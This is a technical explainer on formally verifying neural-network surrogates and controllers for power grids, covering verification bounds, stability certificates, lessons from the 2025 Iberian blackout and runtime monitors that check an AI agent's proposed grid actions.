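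Splitting the domain at 80 MW gives the exact maximum output, 40 MW. For demands up to 80 MW, the second neuron is off and the upper line for the first becomes 0.5d, so the output is at most 40 MW. Above 80 MW, both neurons are on and the output is (d − 40) − (d − 80), which is 40 MW. Interval arithmetic still gives a bound of 60 MW for demands above 80 MW, because it again subtracts the smallest value of the second neuron from the largest value of the first.

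In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing one layer at a time until the bound contains only the inputs. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one pass to that of an ordinary gradient calculation, the basic step in training. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the domain and repeats the calculation on each piece. This method, which also discards pieces as it goes, is called branch-and-bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

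In practice, the verifier first searches for an input that breaks the specification, since one counterexample is enough to prove the network unsafe. If it finds none, it tries a single pass without splitting, and it uses branch-and-bound only if that fails. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive, and the network may be safe or unsafe.

The same approach works for the products in the AC equations. Four linear inequalities enclose a product xy when the ranges of x and y are known. The largest gap between the product and these bounds equals the widths of the two ranges multiplied together and divided by four. The bounds on power are therefore very loose if a network's predicted voltages could vary widely, and halving both widths cuts the largest gap to a quarter.

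### Surrogates for the AC equations

Giraud and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to surrogates for AC optimal power flow on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. They later revised the paper with new results, which this section uses unless stated otherwise. As in the DC study, each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

They compared two kinds of network, a power network and a voltage network. The power network predicts each generator's active power and voltage from the demand. A conventional program then solves the power flow equations to find the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas turn these voltages into currents, line flows and generator outputs.

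This choice determines what a verifier can check. The power network relies on a conventional program that repeats its steps until the answer settles, and the verifier can't analyze such a loop. It can bound the generators' active power and voltage, but not their reactive power, the line flows or the voltages elsewhere. With the voltage network, the verifier can bound all of these quantities. The missing bounds matter because the power network's plans overloaded lines on three of the four grids in tests.

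The researchers trained two versions of each network. The ordinary version was penalised for violating limits on its training examples. For the other version, each round of training used a faster method related to the verifier to calculate a bound on the worst violation over the whole domain, and training reduced this bound along with the prediction error. This increased the training time for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid from about 20 to 28 hours.

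The α,β-CROWN checks after training had a time limit of 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. Each run gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether a violation can exceed a given size, so finding the smallest provable bound took repeated runs. The table gives the results for generator active power in the voltage network. One unit is normally 100 MW on these test grids.

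| Grid | Ordinary training: largest violation in tests | Ordinary training: proved bound | Worst-case penalties: largest violation in tests | Worst-case penalties: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the largest violation found in tests and the proved bound. For the 118-bus grid with penalties, that range is fairly narrow, from 148 to 232 MW. For the 793-bus grid with ordinary training, it runs from 75 to 382,000 MW, although the grid's nominal load is only about 13,000 MW. The upper figure is uninformative because the verifier's lines had become too loose.

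Giraud and colleagues conclude that their training reduces worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude, but the table shows a reduction that large or larger only in the proved bounds. The largest violations found in tests hardly changed on most grids and rose from 10 to 30 MW on the smallest. Part of the improvement in the bounds must come from the network being easier to verify, and nobody knows how much the true worst case fell. This matters less to an operator who needs a guarantee, since only the proved bound counts.

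The other limits show the same pattern. With penalties, the proved bound on voltage violations for the 793-bus grid fell from a physically absurd 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The researchers acknowledge that even this might be too high for widespread use. For line overloads, they proved a bound of zero on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the bound was 2.12 times the line's limit, so the proof does not rule out a current more than three times the line's rating.

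As in the DC study, narrowing the range of demand tightened the bounds for the power network. For every quantity the verifier could check, the bound fell to 5% or less of its original value. The voltage network's bounds stayed large even for very small ranges, because the formulas that turn voltages into power add slack that the verifier can't remove in the time available.

The first version of the paper describes these results as the first verification of all the operating constraints of a large AC surrogate. "Verified" here means that the verifier produced a bound on each violation, so the network may still violate the constraints. A proof that no generator exceeds its limit by more than 466 MW is a valid quantitative guarantee, but the bound is too loose for running a grid.

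If the bound on the worst overload were only 2 MW, engineers could train the network against line limits 2 MW below the real ones and then verify the new network against the real limits. This works only while the bound is small compared with the limit. Engineers can also cap any generator setting at its maximum, as Giraud and colleagues point out. Another generator then has to supply the missing power. Engineers cannot cap a voltage or a line flow this way, because these depend on the state of the whole grid.

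The training penalty applies to the mean violation across the grid, so it can also leave a large violation at one generator. On the 118-bus grid, the penalty reduced violations of more than 70% of the generator constraints to within 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator could still exceed its limit by nearly 11%.

### Predicted power that does not balance

For the neural network that predicts voltages, even a proven bound of zero on line overloads doesn't rule out overloads on the real grid. The proof applies to the predicted voltages, which the grid may be unable to reach. Voltages determine, through the AC equations, how much power each bus takes from the grid. If that doesn't match what customers at the bus are using, the real grid will settle at different voltages, with different line flows.

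The mismatch was small for whole grids but large at individual buses. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage network trained with penalties matched 98.7% of total active demand, but bus by bus it matched only 84.9% of active demand and 72.0% of reactive demand. The network with ordinary training matched 89.5% and 81.7% bus by bus, so on this grid the network with tighter bounds was less realistic.

The problem is worse on lines with very little resistance to alternating current. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line on which an error of 0.01 units in voltage becomes an error of about 50 units in current. The network can predict every voltage to within 1% and still be badly wrong about the flow on that line.

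In the inequality P(H) ≤ ε + δ, the proof gives a small ε for the predicted state, and the imbalance counts toward δ. To close the gap, a proof would have to cover the state the grid actually reaches. The researchers list this as future work, which would involve certifying ranges for the solution of the power flow equations. Those ranges would also make it possible to check the grid's line flows.

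The DC study uses the slack generator to avoid the imbalance, but its proofs assume constant voltage magnitudes. Its clean result for line overloads on the 57-bus grid may therefore not hold under the AC equations.

### How far verification scales

The bounds on large grids are loose partly because computing time is limited, but there is also a theoretical barrier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on the annual competition for these tools, describes a test that illustrates this barrier. The test is built from logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy all the conditions.

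The organisers turn each puzzle into a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for every variable. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle, and a second output becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier can therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution by checking whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero.

No known method solves all such puzzles quickly, so none can verify all ReLU networks quickly either. Because a counterexample is easy to check once found, the problem is NP-complete. With the known exact methods, verification time can double with each additional neuron in the worst case. Many practical networks take far less time, as in the DC study, where verification took minutes, but no one can guarantee this in advance for a given network.

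Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much verification tools have improved within that limit. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft which way to turn. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each of its 186 standard checks, and some checks never finished. The 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP, allowed 116 seconds per check. In 2026 MathWorks published *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for users of its engineering software.

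Grid surrogates have many more inputs than the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. The 793-bus grid has 503 loads, each with active and reactive demand, so its network has up to 1,006 inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 pieces for ACAS Xu and, with all 1,006 inputs, more than 10³⁰² for the grid. Verifiers can split selected inputs instead of all of them, but splitting still can't cover a space of that size.

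α,β-CROWN came first of the seven tools ranked in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Power grids were one of the 25 benchmarks, with networks of up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. The organisers put this benchmark in the extended track, for problems that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main one. Only four of the seven tools entered it, and one of those, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so its "safe" verdicts aren't proofs.

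That benchmark's designers adjusted the permitted violations and the range of demand until a simple automated search could no longer find a counterexample. The resulting thresholds are useful for comparing tools, but a pass doesn't show that equipment could tolerate the violation.

### Bugs, rounding and changes to the grid

A verifier may itself have bugs. In the competition, a tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, which anyone can check by running the network. A "safe" verdict comes with no comparable evidence, and the right answer is usually unknown, so no one will notice if all the tools make the same mistake. The organisers therefore subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one. They also include SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which every network has a hidden counterexample, so a "safe" verdict probably means the verifier has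 a bug.

Tools could supply a certificate with each "safe" verdict, such as a list of all the pieces of the domain and their linear bounds, although the list might have millions of entries.

A network proven to stay below a limit in exact arithmetic can still exceed it slightly when it runs, because of rounding. The proofs treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, a voltage near 1 can be off by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. On the sensitive line mentioned above, where the current changes 5,000 times as much as the voltage, this error becomes 0.0003 units, or 0.03 MW. Different processors may also add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different sums.

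The verifier has the same problem if it rounds its own bounds in the wrong direction. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for rounding. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, but higher precision only reduces rounding errors and doesn't remove them. On a power grid, the practical solution is to require a margin well above the rounding error, which is easy when the margin is 1 MW and the error is 0.03 MW. Rounding error matters most for claims of exactly zero violation, where there may be no margin.

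A bigger gap is that the proofs by Venzke and colleagues assume the grid's layout and line properties stay constant. When a storm or a maintenance crew takes a line out of service, the power spreads differently and the proof for line flows no longer applies. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so covering the loss of any one of them takes 186 further checks, and covering the loss of any two takes 17,205. At the DC study's average of 1.4 minutes per check, the single outages would take more than four hours and the pairs nearly 17 days. The AC checks would take longer.

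The proofs have an advantage over testing because they still hold when the pattern of demand shifts, as long as each load stays in its range. A runtime monitor can check the ranges with a simple comparison. However, the proofs treat each plan as a separate decision and leave out limits on how fast generators can change their output. They also leave out the build-up of errors over a whole run, which is the central difficulty for learned controllers of voltage and frequency.

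### Correcting each plan instead

An operator can also leave the network unverified and correct each of its plans before use. Projection searches the plans that meet all the limits for the one closest to the network's prediction. A warm start gives the prediction to a conventional solver as its starting point. Giraud and colleagues tried both methods in the first version of their paper, using networks with ordinary training.

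Projection gave plans that met the limits but were often expensive. With the voltage network, they cost 0.6% more than the solver's plan on the 57-bus grid and 84% more on the 793-bus grid. With the power network, they cost 185% more on the largest grid. Training with worst-case penalties cut the voltage network's extra cost on the 793-bus grid from 84% to 41%, so such training can be useful even when nobody relies on the proof.

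Warm starts almost always led to the same cost as the solver alone. They saved up to 44% of the solver's time on the smallest grid, but on the larger grids their effect ranged from saving 6% to adding 4%. Projection saved at most 26% and in one case took longer than solving the problem from scratch. With either method, a network that is thousands of times faster than the solver loses nearly all of that advantage if every plan needs a correction that takes seconds.

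The guarantee is much simpler, though, because anyone can put a finished plan and its voltages into the AC equations and check that they meet the limits, without knowing how the neural network works or what it might do with other inputs. The check uses the current layout of the grid, so it still works after a line outage. The correction itself can still fail. In the DC version, projection is a convex problem, and a solver will find an answer whenever one exists. In the AC version, the solver may miss a plan that exists or run out of time, so the operator needs a backup, such as the conventional solver or the last plan that passed the check.

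When a decision is needed every five minutes, there is little reason to accept a network's plan unchecked, because the conventional solver could run about 90 times in that interval on the 793-bus grid. Proofs over a whole domain are more attractive for studies of many thousands of scenarios, where correcting every plan would take hours. But operators run those studies on large grids, where the proved bounds are still too loose to use.

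## Learned controllers for grid voltage and frequency

Proven limits on each output, like those for power-flow networks, are not enough for a voltage or frequency controller, because a series of actions within those limits can still drive the grid away from its target.

Consider a controller that holds the voltage at one bus near a target. When the voltage is too high, it absorbs more reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Let e be the error in kilovolts (kV). The grid's sensitivity x is the drop in voltage for each extra megavar (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) that the controller absorbs. The gain k is the number of megavars it adds per kilovolt of error. The controller adds ke megavars, so the next error is

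e − xke = (1 − xk)e.

Suppose the engineers' model has x = 0.02 and they choose k = 50. Then xk = 1, and the error vanishes in one step. If the true x is 0.05, then xk = 2.5, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. An error of 2 kV becomes −3 kV, then 4.5 kV, and exceeds 100 kV after ten steps if nothing limits the controller.

Real equipment has limits, say 200 Mvar per step. A verifier can prove that no input makes the controller exceed this limit. The controller's third action reaches the limit, and from then on the voltage swings between 4.5 kV above the target and 5.5 kV below it, even though the proof still holds.

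### Certificates for a whole run

A proof about a whole run has to cover the closed loop, meaning the controller and the grid together. Let s be the state of the loop, such as all its voltages and frequencies, and g(s) the state one step later. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that works like height in a bowl. Li and colleagues give its conditions for a target state s*:

- V(s*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other state
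- V(g(s)) < V(s) for every state other than s*

In the voltage example, we can use V = e² as the Lyapunov function. After one step, V becomes (1 − xk)²e², which is smaller than e² exactly when xk is between 0 and 2. This check takes one line of algebra, but finding a Lyapunov function for a real grid can be hard.

The conditions usually hold only in part of the state space, and a large step could carry the state out of that part. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) calculate the smallest value of V among the states outside this verified region that one step from inside it could reach. They claim stability only for starting states with a lower value of V. From such a start, the state can't leave the region, because V would have to increase.

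A Lyapunov function shows that the voltage returns to its target, but the voltage may pass through dangerous values on the way. A barrier function B rules that out with three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every allowed starting state
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(g(s)) ≤ 0 whenever B(s) ≤ 0

If B starts at or below zero, it therefore stays there, and the run never reaches an unsafe state. The state doesn't have to settle, so barrier functions also suit a grid whose demand keeps changing. Suppose an error above 10 kV is unsafe and demand changes can move the voltage by up to d kV per step. With B = |e| − 10, the third condition becomes 10|1 − xk| + d ≤ 10. If xk = 1, the controller can tolerate changes of up to 10 kV per step.

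When the disturbances are random and have no firm upper limit, a supermartingale certificate can bound the probability of harm instead. It is a function R with these properties:

- R(s) ≥ 0 for every state
- R(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state
- from every safe state s, the expected value of R after one step is at most R(s)

If a run starts in state s₀, the probability that it ever reaches an unsafe state is at most R(s₀). To prove this, we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of R then never increases, so after n steps it is still at most R(s₀). We write pₙ for the probability that a run has become unsafe by then. The unsafe runs contribute at least 1 × pₙ to the expected value and the others contribute at least zero, so pₙ ≤ R(s₀) for every n.

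Suppose the true sensitivity matches the model on 90% of steps and is 2.5 times larger on the other 10%, independently each time. The error vanishes on a good step and grows by half on a bad one. Take R = (|e|/10)⁵, which reaches 1 at the unsafe error of 10 kV. Its expected value after one step is 0.1 × 1.5⁵ = 0.76 times its present value, so R is a valid certificate. Starting from 2 kV, the chance of ever reaching 10 kV is at most 0.2⁵, or 3.2 in 10,000. The true chance is one in 10,000, because reaching 10 kV takes four bad steps in a row. R = (|e|/10)² is also valid, but its bound is 4%, 125 times the first bound.

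Demand on a real grid keeps changing at random, so over a long enough time even a good controller may be almost certain to meet a dangerous combination of changes. The third condition can then be relaxed to allow the expected value of R to increase by a small amount c per step, and the same argument gives the bound pₙ ≤ R(s₀) + cn. For a controller that acts every four seconds, c = 10⁻⁸ adds almost 8 percentage points to the bound over a year.

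### A range of grids instead of one

All these proofs assume a model of the grid, and the voltage example showed that a controller can be unstable if the model's sensitivity x is wrong. One remedy is to prove stability for every x in a range. If x can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.05, then xk must be below 2 even when x is 0.05, so k must be below 40. The original gain of 50 fails this test, which can be done before the controller is connected.

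The safest gain gives the factor the same magnitude at both ends of the range. This gain is k = 2/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 28.6, which makes the factor 0.43 at one end and −0.43 at the other. The error then shrinks by at least 57% per step for every x in the range. The proof uses the same function, V = e², for every x, so it still holds if x changes from one step to the next.

The controller is now slower. In the worst case, it needs six steps to bring the error below 1% of its initial size, while the original design needed one step if its model was right. It also tolerates changes of only 5.7 kV per step instead of 10 kV. If the range were tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2, the best gain would be about 9, and the controller would need 23 steps and tolerate only 1.8 kV per step. Measuring the grid more accurately is therefore useful even to an engineer who already has a proof.

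On a grid with many buses, x becomes a matrix X whose entries give the effect of reactive power at each bus on the voltage at every other. The limit k < 2/x becomes a limit of 2/λmax(X) on every controller's slope, where λmax(X) is the largest eigenvalue of X. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) trains neural networks within slope limits that are optimised separately for each bus. In its simulations, average cost was 5.26% lower than under the uniform limit and 18.18% lower than with the best linear controllers. Without slope limits, reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, sometimes produced unstable controllers. The limits are calculated from X, so errors in X can invalidate them.

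### Stability from the shape of the controller

Under some models, engineers can avoid this dependence on X by restricting the controller's shape. The inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid can adjust their reactive power almost continuously. Let fᵢ(eᵢ) be the rate at which the inverter at bus i increases its absorption when the voltage error there is eᵢ. In the usual linear model, the errors obey

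de/dt = −X f(e),

where X is symmetric and positive definite. Take V = ½eᵀX⁻¹e. Its rate of change is −eᵀX⁻¹X f(e), and the two matrices cancel:

dV/dt = −Σ eᵢ fᵢ(eᵢ).

This is negative at every nonzero error if each fᵢ has the same sign as eᵢ. A controller has this property, whatever the true X is, if its output strictly increases with the error and is zero when the error is zero. This shape guarantees stability, so nobody needs to run a verifier on the network.

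The proof still holds when X is wrong, but only because the controller reacts continuously. If it updates in steps, the gain again has an upper limit. In the opening example, an increasing controller with k = 50 made the voltage swing. An inverter that updates many times faster than the grid responds comes close to continuous control. If its measurements arrive late, its control is no longer close to continuous, and the proof would have to include the delay.

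In 2021, Shi, Qu, Low, Anandkumar and Wierman proposed an early learned voltage controller with a stability constraint, as cited in *Learning Local Volt/Var Controllers Towards Efficient Network Operation with Stability Guarantees* (2022). *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes the requirement that every bus has its own increasing controller, and only requires the controllers to be monotone collectively. This seems possible because only the sum in the formula for dV/dt has to be negative. A bus can therefore respond to its neighbours' voltages when the grid has the communication links. The paper builds such controllers from input-convex neural networks and tests them with operating data from the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego.

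Frequency control has a similar theorem. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops until other equipment supplies the missing power. Inverters usually respond in proportion to the drop, which engineers call droop control. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) replaces this proportional response with a neural network at each bus whose only input is the local frequency.

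Their model of an n-bus grid has 2n state variables, a voltage angle and a frequency deviation ωᵢ for each bus. Let uᵢ(ωᵢ) be the amount by which the inverter cuts its power when the frequency is too high, with negative values meaning that it adds power. The Lyapunov function is essentially the grid's kinetic and potential energy, measured from the equilibrium at which all buses share one deviation ω*. Apart from a small extra term that gives a rate of convergence, it changes at the rate

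−Σ (ωᵢ − ω*) [Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*) + uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)],

where Dᵢ is the response of conventional generators and customers' equipment. If uᵢ increases with frequency, both parts of the bracket have the same sign as ωᵢ − ω*, so energy leaves the system. The formula doesn't contain the generators' inertia or the properties of the lines. The same network would therefore be stable after a line outage that leaves the grid connected, provided an equilibrium still exists. The proofs for power-flow networks would need another check for each such outage.

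The increasing shape is also easy to build and check. For example, a network could output 2,000 ReLU(ω) − 1,500 ReLU(ω − 0.1) megawatts for a positive frequency deviation of ω hertz. Its slope is 2,000 megawatts per hertz up to 0.1 Hz and 500 beyond that, so the output always increases with ω. A regulator can check any such sum of ReLU functions by adding up the weights in order of threshold and confirming that no running total is negative.

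Cui and colleagues report that their trained controllers outperformed the best linear droop control in simulation, and that controllers trained without the restriction could be unstable. The simulations used a sixth-order generator model with turbine governors and the inverters' frequency measurement. The theorem covers a simpler second-order model, so the simulations suggest that the controllers are stable in the more detailed model but do not prove it.

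The theorem's safe region is also too large. It includes every starting state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90°, with no limit on the frequencies. Falling energy brings the grid back only while the angles stay within that range, and a generator that starts too fast can leave it. A single generator of inertia m on a line of strength B, with no power flowing and almost no damping, does so whenever its starting ω exceeds √(2B/m). The method of Ledesma Martin and Pauli would fix this by keeping only starting states with low enough energy.

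Stability doesn't limit how far the frequency falls or guarantee that it returns to normal. If a grid loses 500 MW of generation and its equipment responds with a combined 2,500 MW per hertz, the frequency settles 0.2 Hz too low. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies increasing networks to integral control, which keeps adjusting until the frequency returns to normal. Guaranteeing a limit on the initial fall would still need a barrier function or a similar proof.

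### Learning the certificate along with the controller

No such theorem exists for many controllers, such as those that combine measurements from several places in complicated ways. Researchers can instead train a second neural network as the Lyapunov function, then verify both networks. Training enforces the Lyapunov conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier has to check all the states in between. If it finds a state that violates a condition, researchers add that state to the training data and repeat the process.

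Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that training the controller and Lyapunov networks from random starting weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then fit the Lyapunov function V to it, and only then train the two together. Some of their Lyapunov networks have a structure that makes V positive everywhere except at the target, so the verifier only has to prove that V decreases.

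For that proof, they divide the region into cells and solve a mixed-integer program in each one to find the largest possible change in V. α,β-CROWN supplies linear bounds on the equations of motion. If the largest change is negative in every cell, the proof covers the whole region. They then test successive rings around the region to enlarge it without retraining.

The proof leaves out a small area around the target, where V decreases by so little that numerical error matters. Under suitable conditions the state still ends up close to the target and stays there, although it may never settle exactly on it. A grid operator could probably accept this for voltage if the area is much smaller than the permitted range.

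Li and colleagues set up a similar check for a system with two state variables, each between −2 and 2. The check requires V to fall by 10% at each step, up to a tolerance of one in a million. This rate makes the certificate more useful to an operator because it gives an upper limit on recovery time.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the state space into regions where the Lyapunov network V is linear. In each region V is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove V positive. The program then checks that V decreases under the exact equations of motion. In an example with two state variables, each between −10 and 10, a network of eight neurons produced 16 regions. Ten contained violations, which were added to the training data.

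Hyperlyve lists these regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and Yarbrough and colleagues report that verification is roughly ten or more times faster than with leading branch-and-bound verifiers. They also prove that verifying the certificate is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle like those in the verification competition has no solution.

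Problem size is a serious obstacle for grids. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested their method on an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a vehicle-style path-following task. The 57-bus grid from the previous section would have 114 variables in Cui and colleagues' model, and halving each variable's range once would give about 2 × 10³⁴ cells. The monotone controllers avoid this search, so for now they look more practical for large grids if their assumptions hold.

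A certificate learned from one set of equations has the same weakness as the gain of 50 in the opening example. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) estimate the equations from measurements. When the measurements contain errors, they derive conditions that cover every model consistent with the data. This extends the proof over a range of x to more complicated systems. Engineers must first list every mathematical term that might appear in the equations. The list may include unnecessary terms, but the proof doesn't cover effects whose terms are missing, such as a solar farm disconnecting at high voltage.

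### What the Iberian blackout shows about grid models

On 28 April 2025, disconnections of this kind contributed to a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. No AI controller caused the blackout, but the event shows how far equipment can depart from the behaviour engineers expect. A proof about an AI controller would rely on the same expectations.

On 28 April 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first of its kind, caused by overvoltage, and the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years.

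In the half hour before the blackout, the grid operators damped two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. From 12:32, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more within the following two seconds. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and caused further disconnections. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.

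The table compares what rules or operating plans expected of the equipment with what it did.

| Equipment | Expected behaviour | Behaviour on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Large conventional generators | Follow a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time | Several fell short |
| Wind and solar plants | Absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output | Absorbed less as output fell, while the voltage was rising |
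| Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power | Operators connect them by hand | About 58% of capacity was connected at 12:32, with no time to connect the rest |
| Overvoltage protection | Keep plants connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age | Some plants disconnected at lower voltages |
| Automatic load shedding and defence plans | Act mainly against low frequency | Worked as designed but could not stop the collapse |

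ENTSO-E and POWER both explain that the 75% figure is a share of time. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) instead reports it as a share of the required output at critical moments.

Some of the equipment broke the rules, but the wind and solar plants with a fixed ratio followed Spanish regulations. They didn't respond to voltage, so their gain k in the voltage example was zero. The rules for conventional generators didn't specify how quickly they had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for missing the reference value. A model that assumed full compliance could therefore still have been wrong about how well the grid controlled its voltage.

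Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, said its planning always assumed that all units would meet the technical requirements (Insurance Journal, *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage*, 2025). The company denied making any mistakes and blamed the utilities for not absorbing enough reactive power. In its own account, Red Eléctrica (2025) adds that reactors and capacitors worked correctly but can't replace generators that adjust continuously. The utilities' association, AELEC, replied that the operator had chosen to run too few conventional plants and had distributed them badly. The expert panel did not assign liability, but found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

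A proof over a range of sensitivities may not cover this kind of failure. If only 60% of the expected response arrives and xk = 1, the factor is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the error still shrinks. If each kilovolt of error also causes disconnections that raise the voltage by another 0.7 kV, the factor becomes 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and the error grows. The original model would still give a valid proof that the error vanishes in one step. To be useful, the model has to include the disconnections and allow for equipment that responds weakly or not at all.

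The frequency theorem has the same gap, because Cui and colleagues' model holds every voltage magnitude at its nominal value and ignores reactive power. On 28 April the voltage on the 400 kV grid rose from below 420 kV to above 435 kV in little more than a minute. The theorem doesn't apply to such a grid, even if every controller has the required shape. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the loss of synchronism would have occurred even with significantly higher inertia.

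Operators could check some of these assumptions during operation. pv magazine reports that they could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators differed from what they required. A runtime monitor could measure this gap and withdraw the guarantee when it exceeds the range in the proof. The other assumptions are harder to check. Distribution companies lacked production data for generators below 1 MW, most of them rooftop solar, and several plant owners had no fault records. As a result, the panel could not determine why some of the generation disconnected, even after almost a year of investigation.

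## Checking an AI agent's grid actions before they take effect

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, which have billions of parameters and take text as input rather than a list of demands with known ranges. Researchers are already connecting these models to grid software as agents, which work through a task in steps and call other programs. An agent might propose opening a line, changing a generator's output (redispatch) or discharging a battery. Since nobody can bound what it will propose, a guarantee has to come from the components between the agent and the grid.

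### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers had this problem with complex controllers long before language models. One established solution is the Simplex architecture, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain in a tutorial. It combines an unverified main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. In each control period:

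1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what the action would do to the system during the period.
3. If the system would stay safe and end the period in a recoverable state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the backup controller takes over until conditions allow the main controller to return.

A state is recoverable if the backup controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. A state within the limits may not be recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

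Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the resulting theorem: a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe forever. The argument considers one period at a time. If the monitor admits the action, the period is safe and ends in a recoverable state. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup controller acts and, by definition, keeps the system safe and recoverable. Either way, the next period starts in a recoverable state.

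The proof holds for any main controller, so a developer can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof. This avoids a main problem with testing, where every new version needs its own failure-free hours. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, and a system of this kind levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

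### How delay shrinks the set of safe actions

In practice the backup controller doesn't act instantly. The monitor is sound if the backup controller can still keep the system safe from every state the monitor allows, even after the worst possible delay.

Suppose a line must stay below 75 °C and is now at 60 °C. An agent proposes a switching action that would overload it by p percent, and each percent of overload heats the line by 0.15 °C per minute. The backup plan is to reverse the switching, which takes up to D minutes, including the time to notice the overload and send the command. By then the line has reached 60 + 0.15pD degrees, so the monitor can admit the action only if

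0.15pD ≤ 15, or p ≤ 100/D.

The monitor can allow an overload of up to 50% if the delay is two minutes, 20% if it is five minutes, and 10% if it is ten. A switch that usually takes two minutes but sometimes takes ten must be treated as taking ten. If the line is already at 70 °C, the limit for a five-minute delay falls from 20% to under 7%. An action that nobody can reverse is admissible only if it causes no overload.

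The monitor also has to determine which states are recoverable. Engineers can calculate the set of these states in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this becomes intractable for large systems and often gives a set that is much too small. The alternative is to simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that it reaches a known safe condition. This takes only one simulation, as in the line example, but the prediction gets less accurate further into the future. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), knowledge of the recoverable states still constrains the switching rule.

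Damare and colleagues calculated the set in advance for a microgrid, a small grid with its own generators. A neural network controlled a solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. The backup was a conventional droop controller, proved safe using a barrier function. To test how early the monitor would react, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched to the backup after 127 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have passed the limit. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds.

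At that point the voltage was 0.46% below the limit. The proof doesn't account for errors in the microgrid model, but in this configuration the model's voltage differed from an industrial simulator's by at most 0.08%. The neural network itself never triggered the switch in 100 runs on each of three configurations. On the simplest configuration, it reached the target voltage in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the backup.

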